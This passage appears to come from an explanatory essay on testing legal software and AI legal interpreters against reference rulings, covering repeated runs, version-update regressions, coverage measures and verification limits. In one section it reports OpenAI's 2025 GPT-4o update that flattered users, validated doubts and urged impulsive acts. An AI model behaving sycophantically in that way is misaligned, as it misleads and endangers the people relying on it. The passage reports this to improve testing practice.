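The French tax authority, the DGFiP, has its own project to write the income tax in Catala. The work appears to be unfinished, because the project's task list has labels for legal research in progress and for rules still awaiting code. Other labels mark tasks that need a legal interpretation, tasks that the authority has not validated, interpretations that it has validated, and solutions that programmers have coded. Programmers therefore cannot turn an open legal question into an approved answer just by writing the code.

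The same separation is useful for test cases. Suppose the library extends its exemption from readers under 18 to readers under 21 on January 1. The following records all concern a 19-year-old who returns a book ten days late:

| Date returned | Provision | Right fine | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 20 | Rule 2, old version | $2.00 | Head librarian, March 3 |
| January 20 | Rule 2, new version | $0.00 | Head librarian, December 12 |
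| January 5 | Rule 2, version unclear | Undecided | Interpretation required |

In the last case, five of the late days fall before the change and five after it. The fine could be $2 if the old rule covers the whole delay, $1 if each day follows the rule in force at the time, or nothing if only the date of return matters. Neither the programmer nor the program should choose among these answers.

A team can update its suite as follows when the law changes:

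1. **Date every case.** Store the date of the facts and the version of the law that applies to them. Give the program the date as an input if it has to apply more than one version.
2. **Cite the provision.** Name the article that determines the expected output, along with any others it depends on. When an article changes, search for every case that cites it.
3. **Predict the differences.** As with any other change, list the outputs that should change before running the new program.
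4. **Work out the new outputs from the new text.** Have a lawyer do this without seeing the program's answers. If the text is unclear, mark the case as undecided until someone with authority interprets it.
5. **Keep the old cases while the old law still matters.** A tax authority may have to recalculate a 2020 return years later, so the 2021 case should be an addition, not a replacement. Retire an old case only when the system no longer has to decide facts from that period.
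6. **Add cases around the change.** Include facts from just before and just after the new law takes effect, and amounts or ages on either side of each new limit. For the library, these include readers aged 20 and 21.
7. **Record who approved each change.** Store the person's name, the date and the legal reason with the new output, so that a later reader can distinguish a legal decision from a programmer's decision to accept whatever the program returned.
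8. **Rerun the suite and investigate every surprise.** An output that should have changed but did not may mean that the program is still applying the old law.

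## Checking an AI legal interpreter against reference rulings

Unlike a program in Catala, an AI legal interpreter has no lines of code to match to articles of law, so a tester can judge it only by its answers. An agency that pays housing benefit could check each new version as follows:

1. Write each reference ruling as facts, a question and an outcome, and store the tribunal's reasons separately.
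2. Fix the prompt (everything the model receives), the settings and the model version.
3. Run every case several times.
4. Score the outcome, and score the reasons separately.
5. Compare the scores with the previous version's, case by case.
6. Apply a pass rule that the agency chose before it saw any results.

### Writing a ruling as a test case

Suppose the law pays housing benefit only for a tenant's main home, and a tribunal has decided an appeal by a tenant who went away for a while. The agency could store the ruling like this:

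| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Legal text | Benefit is payable for the tenant's main home and continues during a temporary absence. |
| Facts | The tenant spent five months in another city caring for her father. She kept paying the rent, left her furniture in the flat and told the landlord she would be back in spring. |
| Question | Was she entitled to benefit for those five months? |
| Outcome | Yes |
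| Reasons | An absence is temporary if the tenant intends to return and can realistically do so. |

The interpreter receives the first three parts, and the agency keeps the other two for scoring.

The facts need the most care. A tribunal usually writes its account of them after reaching its conclusion, and a phrase such as "during her temporary absence" reveals the answer. The tribunal may also leave out details it considered irrelevant, but a new applicant's file will be full of such details. Someone who does not know the outcome should therefore write the facts from the papers the parties submitted.

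A published ruling may also have been in the model's training data, so a right answer may only show that the model memorized the case. To avoid this, the agency can use unpublished rulings, or rulings issued after the model's training ended. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, ran a check of this kind with 119 commercial contracts. Two of their models finished training in August 2025, and 112 of the contracts were written later. Both models did as well on those 112 as on the whole set.

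### Right outcomes for the wrong reasons

Critics doubt that anyone can test legal interpretation. Arbel and Hoffman quote an objection by James Grimmelmann and two colleagues that "there is no accessible source of ground truth for legal meaning." To get around this, Arbel and Hoffman took three real contracts and hid one clause of each from readers. They invented a dispute that the hidden clause would settle, asked readers to work out the result from the rest of the contract, and treated the hidden clause's result as the right answer.

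Guessing among the four options would be right 25% of the time. The 465 members of the public chose correctly 55% of the time, and the 48 lawyers and judges 59%. Six language models, each run 20 times, averaged 88%. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, made no mistakes, while GLM 5.1 scored 70%. These were leading models in early 2026, but newer ones have since superseded them.

One of the contracts shows why an agency should score the reasons too. A drinks company told its supplier that it expected to need 110,000 extra bottles, then refused to take them. The hidden clause made the company pay either the current market price or the cost of materials and storage. In 84 runs, the models correctly answered that the company had to pay, so a suite that stored only that answer would have passed all 84. When a follow-up question asked at what price, the models answered incorrectly in every run, and in 81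 they chose the price in the original contract.

An interpreter could make the same kind of mistake about the tenant. It might correctly conclude that she was entitled, but give as its reason that any absence of less than six months is temporary, which is not the law. A tenant who is away for seven months would then get the wrong answer. The agency can test for this with follow-up questions that have definite answers, such as whether she would still be entitled if she had given up her lease. It can also list the points the ruling depended on and check the interpreter's explanation for each.

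Checking explanations takes time, so the agency may want another model to do it. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 models comparing pairs of answers. Two of them, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were highly consistent when they judged the same pair again. But they favored answers in one position, choosing them about 69% and 63% of the time, respectively, when an unbiased judge would have done so half the time. A model that grades explanations therefore needs its own test, in which people grade some of the same explanations without seeing the model's verdicts.

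Agreement on outcomes can mislead as well. If the tribunal rejected 160 of 200 appeals, an interpreter that always answers "no" will match 80% of the rulings. Cohen's κ, which Norman and colleagues used, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

The interpreter that always outputs "no" would agree with the tribunal 80% of the time by chance, so its κ is zero. The agency should also include enough successful appeals among the reference rulings that such an interpreter clearly fails.

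### Whether the answer depends on the legal text

A model can also get a ruling right without using the legal text. When Arbel and Hoffman gave the models only the contracts' titles, accuracy fell from 88% to 68%. Nearly all of the drop came from one of the three contracts. The models did about as well on the other two without reading them, presumably because their clauses were typical of such deals.

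The results for the 119 contracts were similar. The models recovered 94% of the hidden clauses that followed the usual legal or commercial practice, but only 60% of those that departed from it. (A model sorted the clauses, so the split is approximate.) All six models missed the same five clauses, each of which reversed the usual practice. Adding a second model would not have exposed those mistakes, as with Knight and Leveson's student programmers.

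The agency can run each reference ruling once without the legal text and once with a text that requires the opposite outcome. If the answer stays the same every time, the case tests what the model learned about housing law in training. Such cases will be least useful after a reform, when the new rule may differ from everything in the training data.

These results support using models to read a document closely. They are weaker evidence about statutes, because a contract means what two parties agreed, while the right reading of a statute may depend on rulings that courts have not yet made.

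### Wording and surrounding rules

American judges often ask how an ordinary speaker of English would understand a legal term, and at least one federal judge has put such questions to a language model. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested whether the answers depend on how the question is worded. They asked 15 models about 138 short insurance disputes, such as whether a damaged GPS device counts as a car accessory, and worded the question about each dispute in nine ways. Some wordings reversed "yes or no" to "no or yes". Others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with the statement that the person was covered, or with the statement that the person was not.

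The 15 models and 138 disputes made 2,070 combinations, and the model reached the same conclusion under all nine wordings in only nine of them. GPT-4 accounted for five of those nine combinations and was the steadiest model, usually giving the same answer under seven or eight of the wordings. Three models gave the same answer to all 138 disputes when asked the plain question.

The researchers also had answers from more than 1,300 people. At best, GPT-4's results predicted the majority's view in 83% of the disputes, even after the researchers used the human answers to set the dividing line between "covered" and "not covered". Always predicting "covered" would have been right in 61% of the disputes.

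The test included questions that people also struggle with, such as "do you disagree that John is not covered?" Without the four most troublesome wordings, a third of the combinations were consistent. The models also had to answer without reasoning first. All 15 have since been superseded, and one was GPT-2, from 2019. Purushothama and colleagues chose models with little training beyond the initial training on large amounts of text because the judge had argued that this training made models good guides to ordinary usage. Their results count strongly against that argument but don't show how a current model would do.

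In a more recent study, Arbel and Hoffman took a further set of 145 contracts and asked models in separate sessions whether one party should win and whether the other should. The two answers were consistent about 85% of the time. That is much steadier than in the earlier comparison, but a party who could choose the wording would still gain something in the remaining 15%. An agency should fix one wording for official use, also run each case in two or three other plain wordings, and treat any change of outcome as a failure.

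Other rules in the prompt can change the answer too. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) gave six models 500 conversations between a person and an AI system. The models judged whether the AI's replies broke any of 57 rules, which the researchers had simplified from OpenAI's guidelines for its models. Each model judged the rules one at a time and all together, five times each way.

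Depending on the model, between 65% and 79% of the rules got significantly different verdicts when the model was given one rule alone than when it was given all 57. The model was almost always more lenient with the full set. In one conversation, an AI system told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and advised trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that this broke the rule against regulated advice when given only that rule, but found no violation when given the full set.

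The overall verdict also conflicted with the separate ones more often as the set grew. This happened in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations with two rules and in 40% to 80% with all 57. Part of the increase may come from errors adding up across rules. If a model wrongly reports a violation in 1% of separate judgments, it will report at least one among 57 rules in 44% of harmless conversations. But that cannot explain why the same rule got more lenient verdicts in the full set.

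There were no official right answers, so the study does not show which verdicts were mistaken. Lawyers, too, read a provision in light of those around it. The models were recent, though mostly smaller than the leading ones. Requiring a verdict on each rule before the overall one made three models more consistent and two less so. Training one model, Gemma 4, to match its separate verdicts cut the share of conversations in which it was inconsistent from 71% to 38%. Rewriting the rules to specify which take priority also helped.

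If the agency adds ten more sections of the statute to the prompt, it has changed the system, even if the model is the same. It should rerun the suite, and the test prompt should contain exactly as much law as the prompt used for real applicants.

### How many runs, and how many misses

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so a reference ruling can be a flaky test. Suppose an interpreter gives the reference answer 98% of the time on each of 200 cases. The chance that it gets all 200 right in one run of the suite is

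0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 1.8%.

A rule that requires a perfect run would nearly always reject this interpreter. If the agency reran the suite until everything passed, it would need about 57 attempts on average, and the final pass would mean very little.

A single run is also bad at finding weak cases. A case the interpreter gets right only 70% of the time usually passes one run, but it passes five in a row only 17% of the time (0.7⁵). Requiring five right answers out of five is too strict, though, for cases the interpreter handles reliably. A case it gets right 98% of the time would still fail about 10% of the time, which makes roughly 19 false alarms in a suite of 200 such cases. Accepting three out of five removes nearly all the false alarms but passes the weak case 84% of the time.

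More runs make it possible to keep both kinds of error low. With 30 runs and at most four wrong answers, the weak case passes only 3% of the time, while a suite of 200 good cases passes 94% of the time. This takes 6,000 runs, and the agency can save more than half of them by working in two stages:

1. Run each case ten times. If all ten answers are right, the case passes.
2. Run every other case 20 more times. It passes if no more than four of its 30 answers are wrong.
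3. The suite passes if every case does.

| Requirement for each case | Chance that a 70% case passes | Chance that 200 cases at 98% all pass | Runs for 200 cases at 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 70% | 1.8% | 200 |
| 5 of 5 | 17% | Almost zero | 1,000 |
| At least 3 of 5 | 84% | 98% | 1,000 |
| At least 26 of 30 | 3% | 94% | 6,000 |
| Two stages | 5% | 95% | About 2,700 |

The agency has to decide beforehand what reliability is good enough and what is unacceptably low. The two-stage rule distinguishes 98% reliability from 70%, but if the interpreter gets a case wrong one time in ten, the rule would still pass that case about 84% of the time. Detecting smaller weaknesses takes more runs, and the agency may want to reserve the extra runs for rulings where a mistake could lead to someone losing their home.

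The test should also use the procedure that the agency will use for applicants. If the agency runs the interpreter once per applicant, a case that the interpreter gets right 98% of the time will be decided wrongly for one applicant in 50 with those facts. If the agency takes the majority of five runs, that falls to about one in 13,000. A majority vote helps much less with a case at 70%, which is still decided wrongly 16% of the time. It makes the results worse for a case at 40%, because the wrong answer usually wins the vote.

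Some models have a setting that removes most of the randomness from their answers. With this setting, repeating a question gives nearly the same answer each time, but rewording it may still change the answer, so the agency should use its extra runs to test different wordings.

### Rulings lost in an update

Suppose the old version of the interpreter gets 180 of 200 reference rulings right and the new version gets 186. The new version looks better, but the totals hide what happened to individual cases:

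| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 174 | 6 | 180 |
| Old version wrong | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 186 | 14 | 200 |

The new version corrected 12 rulings but got six wrong that the old version had got right. These six are negative flips, so the negative flip rate is 6/180, or 3.3%. If all six concern temporary absences, the update may have damaged the interpreter's reading of that provision, so the agency should also report results for each provision.

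Some apparent flips are noise. If both versions answer every case correctly 98% of the time and the agency runs each version once, about four of the 200 cases (200 × 0.98 × 0.02) will look like negative flips although nothing has changed. The agency should compare how often each version gets a case right over many runs. It should investigate if a case drops from 30 right answers in 30 runs to 21, but not if it drops to 29.

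Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, suggest also tracking the share of cases whose outcome changed in either direction. Here that is 18 of 200, or 9%. A change may be an improvement, so the agency can use this measure only to find cases to read. They recommend testing each update on a fresh set of cases as well as the permanent one, which also helps with the problem of reusing a suite.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, measured negative flips in five updates of small models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. They used two sets of questions each in multiple-choice, mathematics and programming. The new versions got wrong between 2.6% and 55.2% of the questions that the old versions had answered correctly. The highest rate was on a set of hard mathematics problems, when Mistral went from version 0.2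 to 0.3. Accuracy rose by 1.8 percentage points, but the new version got wrong 248 of the 449 problems that the old version had solved.

On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, every update got wrong between 25% and 29% of the questions that the old version had answered correctly. Some of those correct answers were probably lucky guesses, since the models had to answer without reasoning and the old versions got fewer than half the questions right. An updated model can easily miss a question that the old version got right by luck, which is another reason to run each reference ruling many times before relying on the old result.

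Sheng and Lu also tried to predict which answers would flip. One possible warning sign was the new model's low confidence in its answer, and others measured how differently the two versions rated the same answer. They scored each sign by the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen flip as riskier than a randomly chosen answer that did not flip, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On MMLU-Pro, the new model's confidence scored 0.82 to 0.85 on only the questions the old version had got right. In real use nobody knows which questions those are, and across all questions the score fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. Comparing the versions helped more often on hard mathematics and programming, but no sign was best for every task and update.

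The researchers then tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model in three of the settings. When they picked those questions using signs that compared the two versions, this repaired 27% to 31% of the negative flips. But it also lost some of the new model's improvements, and overall accuracy clearly rose in only one setting, by 1.8 points. Even that gain may be overstated, because they chose the signs after seeing the results.

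The models have 7 to 9 billion parameters, date from 2023 to 2025 and have since been superseded. Some of the programming results rest on as few as ten flips, and none of the tasks involved law. Detecting the signs also requires a model's internal calculations, which companies that sell access to their models usually do not provide. For now, an agency cannot predict its lost rulings well enough to skip running the cases.

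### Frozen suites in practice

*Alteron* (Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad, 2026) describes a tool that applies a fixed test suite to successive versions of a text classifier, a model that sorts texts into categories. The suite consists of metamorphic relations, such as the rule that extra spaces in a sentence should not change its category. The tool stores each version's answers, and it stores the test cases with a digital fingerprint so anyone can check that nobody has altered them. It compares two versions only on texts that both classify correctly in their original form.

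The researchers tested the tool on four versions of a classifier from the BERT family, an older type of language model: the original, a retrained version, a smaller model compressed from the retrained one, and that smaller model with its numbers stored less precisely. The tool flagged 16 regressions, 11 of them serious enough to block a release. In one comparison, an agency checking only accuracy on the original texts would have seen retraining raise it from 46% to 73%, but missed that the share of texts that kept their category when extra spaces were added fell from 69% to 45%.

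In *Alteron*, the researchers controlled every version, but an agency that buys access to a model over the internet may not know when the model changes. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, warns that such a change can make a product worse after it has passed its tests, even though nobody has touched the product's own code.

In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose that customers write down what they require of the model, group their tests by type of risk, and refuse any update that falls below a set standard in any group. For example, a customer might require a 95% pass rate for complex code and no security violations. They tried this with 25 programming prompts on seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6, and ran each prompt three to five times.

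The later models were not always better at following instructions. Sonnet 4 wrote one program in the wrong programming language, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its answers in unrequested extra data. A database function from Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed one the next, which the researchers took as a sign of an unannounced change. With so few runs, ordinary randomness explains the failure just as well, and the researchers also saw identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another. They set their pass marks by intuition and say nobody yet has a sound method for choosing them. Newer models have superseded all seven models.

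Unannounced changes do happen, though. Chishti and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic, the maker of Claude, on three bugs in August 2025. One of them misrouted up to 16% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 while customers kept using the same model name. An agency should ask for a dated version that the provider promises not to change, or run a model on its own computers. It should also rerun some of the cases every week, even if nobody has announced an update.

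### An update that passed its checks

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users were then using. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

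Before release, the update had looked good in OpenAI's automatic evaluations, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to release the update. Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's account of the episode to a good report on a system outage, except that the fault was in the model's personality.

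Reference rulings could miss the same fault, because a sycophantic interpreter may get every case right when the stored facts include no one's opinion of the claim. Real applicants often add that they are sure they qualify, and an official may add that the claim looks doubtful. The agency can run each case in three versions: with the applicant's opinion, with the official's, and with neither. The outcome should be the same in all three.

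### An AI arbitrator in use

An AI system already drafts decisions in some private disputes. The American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) announced on November 3, 2025, that parties could use the system in construction cases with two parties and no hearing. Both parties have to agree. Gorer's *AI Arbitration* (2026) describes how the system reads the submissions, identifies the issues, summarizes the case and drafts an award. A human arbitrator then reviews the draft and signs the final award, so the American Arbitration Association (2025) says the AI does not decide cases on its own. The association also says the system saves 20% to 25% in time and at least 35% in cost.

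The law firm Gowling WLG reports that the developers trained the system on more than 1,500 construction awards. *AI arbitrators*, an article by the law firm Travers Smith, adds that they refined it with examples that experts had labeled.

But training on past awards is different from testing against them. A party considering the system should therefore ask how many awards the developers kept out of training, how often the drafts matched those awards, and whether anyone compared the reasons. It should also ask how often the human arbitrators change a draft. If they rarely do, the drafts may be very good, or the arbitrators may be relying on them too much. Abbas and colleagues cite research showing that both experts and novices tend to trust automated suggestions too readily. To find out which explanation is right, the association could have some arbitrators decide a case before seeing the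 draft.

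## Which guarantees carry over to the AI interpreter

Suppose the housing benefit agency's interpreter passes its tests on all 200 reference rulings. Each guarantee that a passed test suite can give for ordinary software depends on some condition, and an AI interpreter meets only some of these conditions.

### Changes on the stored cases

A rerun reveals every change in the stored outputs only if the system always gives the same output for the same input. A language model usually doesn't, but the agency can compare how often each version gets a ruling right over many runs. The no-change claim therefore carries over as a claim about these frequencies, as long as the agency holds everything else fixed.

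That includes the model, the wording of the prompt, and any similar past cases that the system looks up and adds to the prompt as examples. *DA-RAC* (Wu, Anand and colleagues, 2026) tested how such examples affect a model that judges which of two answers is better. On 50 items, GPT-4o-mini agreed with people 70% of the time without examples, 52% with randomly chosen examples, and 91% with examples similar to the item. For the newer GPT-5.1, the figures were 73%, 76% and 85%, so random examples did no harm, but the choice of examples still mattered. The exact percentages are not very reliable, because the correct label was the same for every item. Still, if the interpreter looks up rulings to use as examples, adding a ruling to its library changes the system, and the agency should rerun the suite.

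### Cases outside the suite

Safe test selection can skip tests that run none of the changed code because edits to an ordinary program are local. Retraining a model changes numbers that the model uses for every answer, so an update meant to improve decisions about disability could also change decisions about temporary absence. The agency therefore has to rerun the whole test suite after every update. Even then, it can't assume that the new version decides cases outside the test suite correctly, no matter how long the old version did.

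The agency can restore some locality by giving each benefit its own model and prompt, and using an ordinary program to send each claim to the right model. An update to one model then cannot affect claims that go to another.

It could also have a model translate the law into an ordinary program once, ask lawyers to check the translation, and use that program to decide claims. Later edits would then be local again. But the lawyers' check is essential. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026), nine models each translated ten legal provisions into formal logic, and only about half of the 304 pairs of translations that overlapped enough for a useful comparison were logically equivalent. Models that seemed to agree on the legal concepts could still reach different decisions in many cases. Translation helps less with a phrase like "temporary absence", because somebody still has to decide whether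 the facts fit it.

### Neuron coverage

Coverage is informative for the library's program because the program's branches correspond to rules, such as the exemption for readers under 18. A neural network has no such branches. According to an abstract published by the software engineering conference ICSE (2019), this is why testers cannot apply code coverage to networks.

*DeepXplore* (2017) proposed measuring neuron coverage instead, which is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test. A neuron is a unit that calculates one number from other numbers. In one set of experiments, 10,000 images of handwritten digits covered 58% to 84% of the neurons, depending on the network. *DeepXplore* concluded that neuron coverage measures the thoroughness of tests much better than code coverage does.

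But thoroughness matters only if it helps find faults. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, generated 2,095 suites of slightly altered images and checked whether suites with higher neuron coverage fooled the networks more often. Only two of their 64 results showed a strong positive correlation, and 33 showed a negative one. Raising coverage also tended to make the images less realistic. Coverage also depends heavily on the threshold above which a neuron counts as covered. In their six-neuron example, the same test covers 67% of neurons at a threshold of 0 and 17% at a threshold of 0.75.

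A later measure, NLC, avoids thresholds by calculating how widely the neurons' outputs vary. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) showed that adding tests can lower the NLC score. If two tests give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, even though the larger suite still includes the first two tests. NLC's inventors had suggested ignoring tests that lower the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. NLC also has no maximum, so a tester cannot tell when to stop.

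Most of this research used networks that process images. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested seven such measures on language models, including Llama 2 and BERT. In 26 of 33 comparisons on classification tasks, the measures correctly ranked a varied set of texts above sets made by slightly altering a few texts. But inputs designed to cause errors raised coverage by only 0.32% more than inputs with harmless random changes did.

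The agency might therefore be able to use neuron coverage to detect that many of its 200 rulings are nearly the same, but not to find which parts of the law the rulings leave out. It could calculate neuron coverage only with access to the model's internal workings.

### Coverage by provision and fact pattern

The agency can instead measure how much of the law its reference rulings cover. The simplest way is to list every provision the interpreter applies and count the rulings that depended on each one. A provision with no rulings is untested, like a line of code that no test runs.

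*Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) describes a way to automate a similar count for software requirements. The method measures the probability a language model assigns to a test's text when the prompt contains all the requirements. It then directs the model's attention to one requirement and counts that requirement as covered if the probability rises enough. For 200 rulings, a lawyer can probably make the count more reliably by reading the reasons.

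The interpreter may reach the same outcome as a ruling without using the provision that the ruling depends on. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025), a study of the US tax code, therefore scored whether a model identified and applied all the relevant provisions, separately from whether its answer was right. The agency could count a provision as covered only when the interpreter's explanation applies it correctly, although a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer.

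One ruling per provision is still very little. Whether an absence is temporary may depend on several facts:

| Fact | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Reason for the absence | Caring for a relative, work, prison |
| Length | Under three months, three to 12 months, over a year |
| What happened to the home | Left empty, lent to a friend, sublet |
| Intention to return | Firm, undecided, none |

These make 3⁴ = 81 combinations. Nine well-chosen cases can cover every pair of values, such as prison together with subletting. Testers call this combinatorial coverage. *M³-Test* (2026), which applies it to models that answer questions about images, notes that the guarantee depends on how the tester divides the inputs into factors. If the tenant's age also matters and nobody lists it, the nine cases can reach full coverage without testing the effect of age. They can also miss a mistake that appears only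 when three facts occur together.

Real rulings seldom fit such a plan, so lawyers would have to decide some invented cases. Even then, coverage by provision and fact pattern shows only where the suite has gaps. Like branch coverage, it does not show that the interpreter will correctly decide another case with the same pattern.

### Proof from a finite number of tests

Three tests proved the library's program correct because the tester knew what form the program took. Nobody has a comparably useful limit on what a large language model might do. A limit exists in principle because a model has a finite number of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. According to the 1976 result on finite sets of programs, the expected number of tests needed is at most the logarithm of the number of possible programs. For a model with a billion 16-bit parameters, that logarithm is more than 10 billion,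 and each test would need a known right answer.

Trying every input is even less practical. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a tester who sees only a model's inputs and outputs may have to try every possible text to prove a claim about all of them. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of just ten pieces, and the facts of a housing case take up hundreds of pieces. The paper proposes approximating a language model with a weighted automaton, which is like the turnstile's finite-state machine but has numbers, such as probabilities, attached to its transitions. So far, the conversion covers only a single-layer model.

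Verification tools analyze the network itself to calculate what it could do with a whole range of inputs at once. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives a small example of why this is hard. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each lie between −1 and 1. The first layer calculates their sum and their difference, and the second adds those results to get 2x₁, so the true output lies between −2 and 2. A simple tool calculates that the sum and the difference each lie between −2 and 2, but it doesn't track that both depend on the same inputs, so it gives a range of −4 to 4 for the output.

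This error can grow with every layer. The tool never confirms a false claim, but it often cannot confirm a true one. More precise tools split the range into smaller parts and check each one, which takes more time and memory. For a common type of network, the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call verification an open problem. The competition shows the size of the networks that researchers try to verify. The largest was an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The benchmark for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, used two image classifiers with at most 76,000 parameters each. A network that classified sentences had only 4,000. Even a small language model with 7 billion parameters is about 90,000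 times as large as the transformers in that benchmark.

Even with larger computers, verification would require a precise claim. For the transformers, the claim was that changing each color value by up to 1/255 would not change the classification. The agency would like to verify that describing the same facts in different words never changes the outcome, but nobody can define "the same facts in different words" as a range of numbers.

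Restricting the input can make exhaustive testing possible again. If applicants filled in a form with the four facts in the table, and the interpreter received nothing else, there would be only 81 possible inputs. The agency could run each one 30 times, 2,430 runs in total, and have a lawyer decide what every outcome should be. But it would lose any detail that didn't fit the form, and with only 81 inputs it could store the lawyer's answers and do without the AI.

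### What 200 passes say about the next applicant

If an interpreter reads ordinary case files, the agency has to estimate how often the interpreter errs. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) similarly aims to bound the probability of unsafe outputs instead of proving that they never occur.

By the 3/n rule, 200 passes out of 200 would support an upper limit of about 1.5% on the error rate. If the agency decides 100,000 claims a year, up to about 1,500 of those decisions could still be wrong. Here n is the number of cases, not the number of repeated runs, and every wrong decision has to count as a failure. The agency therefore cannot combine this calculation with a rule that passes a case with four wrong answers out of 30.

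The larger problem is that the 200 cases have to be a random sample of the claims the interpreter will decide, and published rulings aren't, because most disputes never reach a ruling. In Priest and Klein's 1984 model, which *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026) summarizes, a dispute goes to trial when the two sides' estimates of the plaintiff's chances differ by more than settling would save.

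Suppose a tenant claims $10,000 in unpaid benefit. She thinks she has a 70% chance of winning, the agency thinks she has a 40% chance, and a hearing would cost each side $1,000 more than a settlement. She will accept no less than $6,000, which is her expected $7,000 minus the extra $1,000. The agency will pay no more than $5,000, which is its expected $4,000 plus the extra $1,000. No amount satisfies both, so they go to a hearing. If the agency had put her chance at 60%, it would have paid up to $7,000, and they could have settled.

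When the law and the facts are clear, both sides usually predict similar outcomes and settle, so the disputes that go to trial are mostly close ones. Studies of trial rates and win rates support this selection effect, but not the simple prediction that plaintiffs win half of all trials. Other models explain trials by what one side knows and the other doesn't, and research also finds that litigants and their lawyers tend to be overconfident. A benefits agency may not bargain over claims, but a similar selection seems likely if tenants with hopeless cases don't appeal and the agency corrects its obvious mistakes before a hearing.

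An interpreter that passes 200 difficult cases won't necessarily do even better on routine ones, though a person plausibly would. Routine files have problems that a published ruling leaves out, such as missing documents, confusing dates and irrelevant details. Some provisions may never produce a ruling because the sums are too small to dispute. Famous rulings are less representative still, and the model has probably seen them in training. An agency can't tell from the selected cases whether the true error rate is higher or lower than 1.5%.

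### Rulings as right answers

The tested-case claim depends on the stored outputs being right, and reference rulings have an advantage over most golden outputs in this respect. The library's stored fine of $0 for an 18-year-old is wrong even if the programmer approved it, because it contradicts the library's rule. But a legal system can give a tribunal the authority to settle a case, and the agency can adopt the tribunal's decisions as the standard. Those decisions are then right by stipulation, at least until a higher court or a new law changes them.

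The stipulation covers only the outcome. The interpreter can still reach that outcome for a wrong reason, and the text may have had more than one reasonable reading before the tribunal chose one.

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) gives the example of *Snell*, an American insurance dispute over whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping". The word can mean improving how land looks, maintaining plants or altering the site more generally. Judge Kevin Newsom asked a language model. With some prompts, it answered that installing a trampoline could be landscaping, and with others it gave the opposite answer. The paper uses the term "ambiguity collapse" for a model's choice of a single meaning when several are legitimate. A judge would normally compare the meanings and publish reasons that others could criticize or appeal.

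A steadier model would not solve this problem. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that agreement among models can be worse than disagreement, because it makes a contested reading look like the only one. The agency should therefore not treat a second model's agreement as evidence that a disputed text has a clear meaning.

A text with competing readings can still make a useful test case if the expected output is that the question is open. The interpreter passes if it explains those readings and refers the claim to an official, and fails if it simply chooses one. The suite also needs enough clear cases that an interpreter that refers every claim will fail.

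Inconsistent answers can help identify these cases. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a content moderation system that checks each post against several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the system sends the post to the people who write the policy, who may need to clarify it. The agency could do the same with a statute. But models also change their answers for reasons unrelated to ambiguity, so the agency should first measure how often this happens on cases that lawyers consider clear.

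### An audit of amended law

A stipulated answer stays correct only until the relevant law changes. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, tested three AI systems on 60 disputes under Indian contract law. They removed names, dates and places to make it harder for the systems to recognize famous cases. Ten of the disputes concerned a 2018 amendment on specific performance, a court order that makes someone carry out a contract. Judges used to have discretion over whether to grant this order, but since the amendment they must grant it, with some exceptions.

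| System | First 50 cases | Amended law | All 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | 46 of 50 | 7 of 10 | 53 of 60 |
| Perplexity | 40 of 50 | 6 of 10 | 46 of 60 |
| Meta AI | 36 of 50 | 5 of 10 | 41 of 60 |

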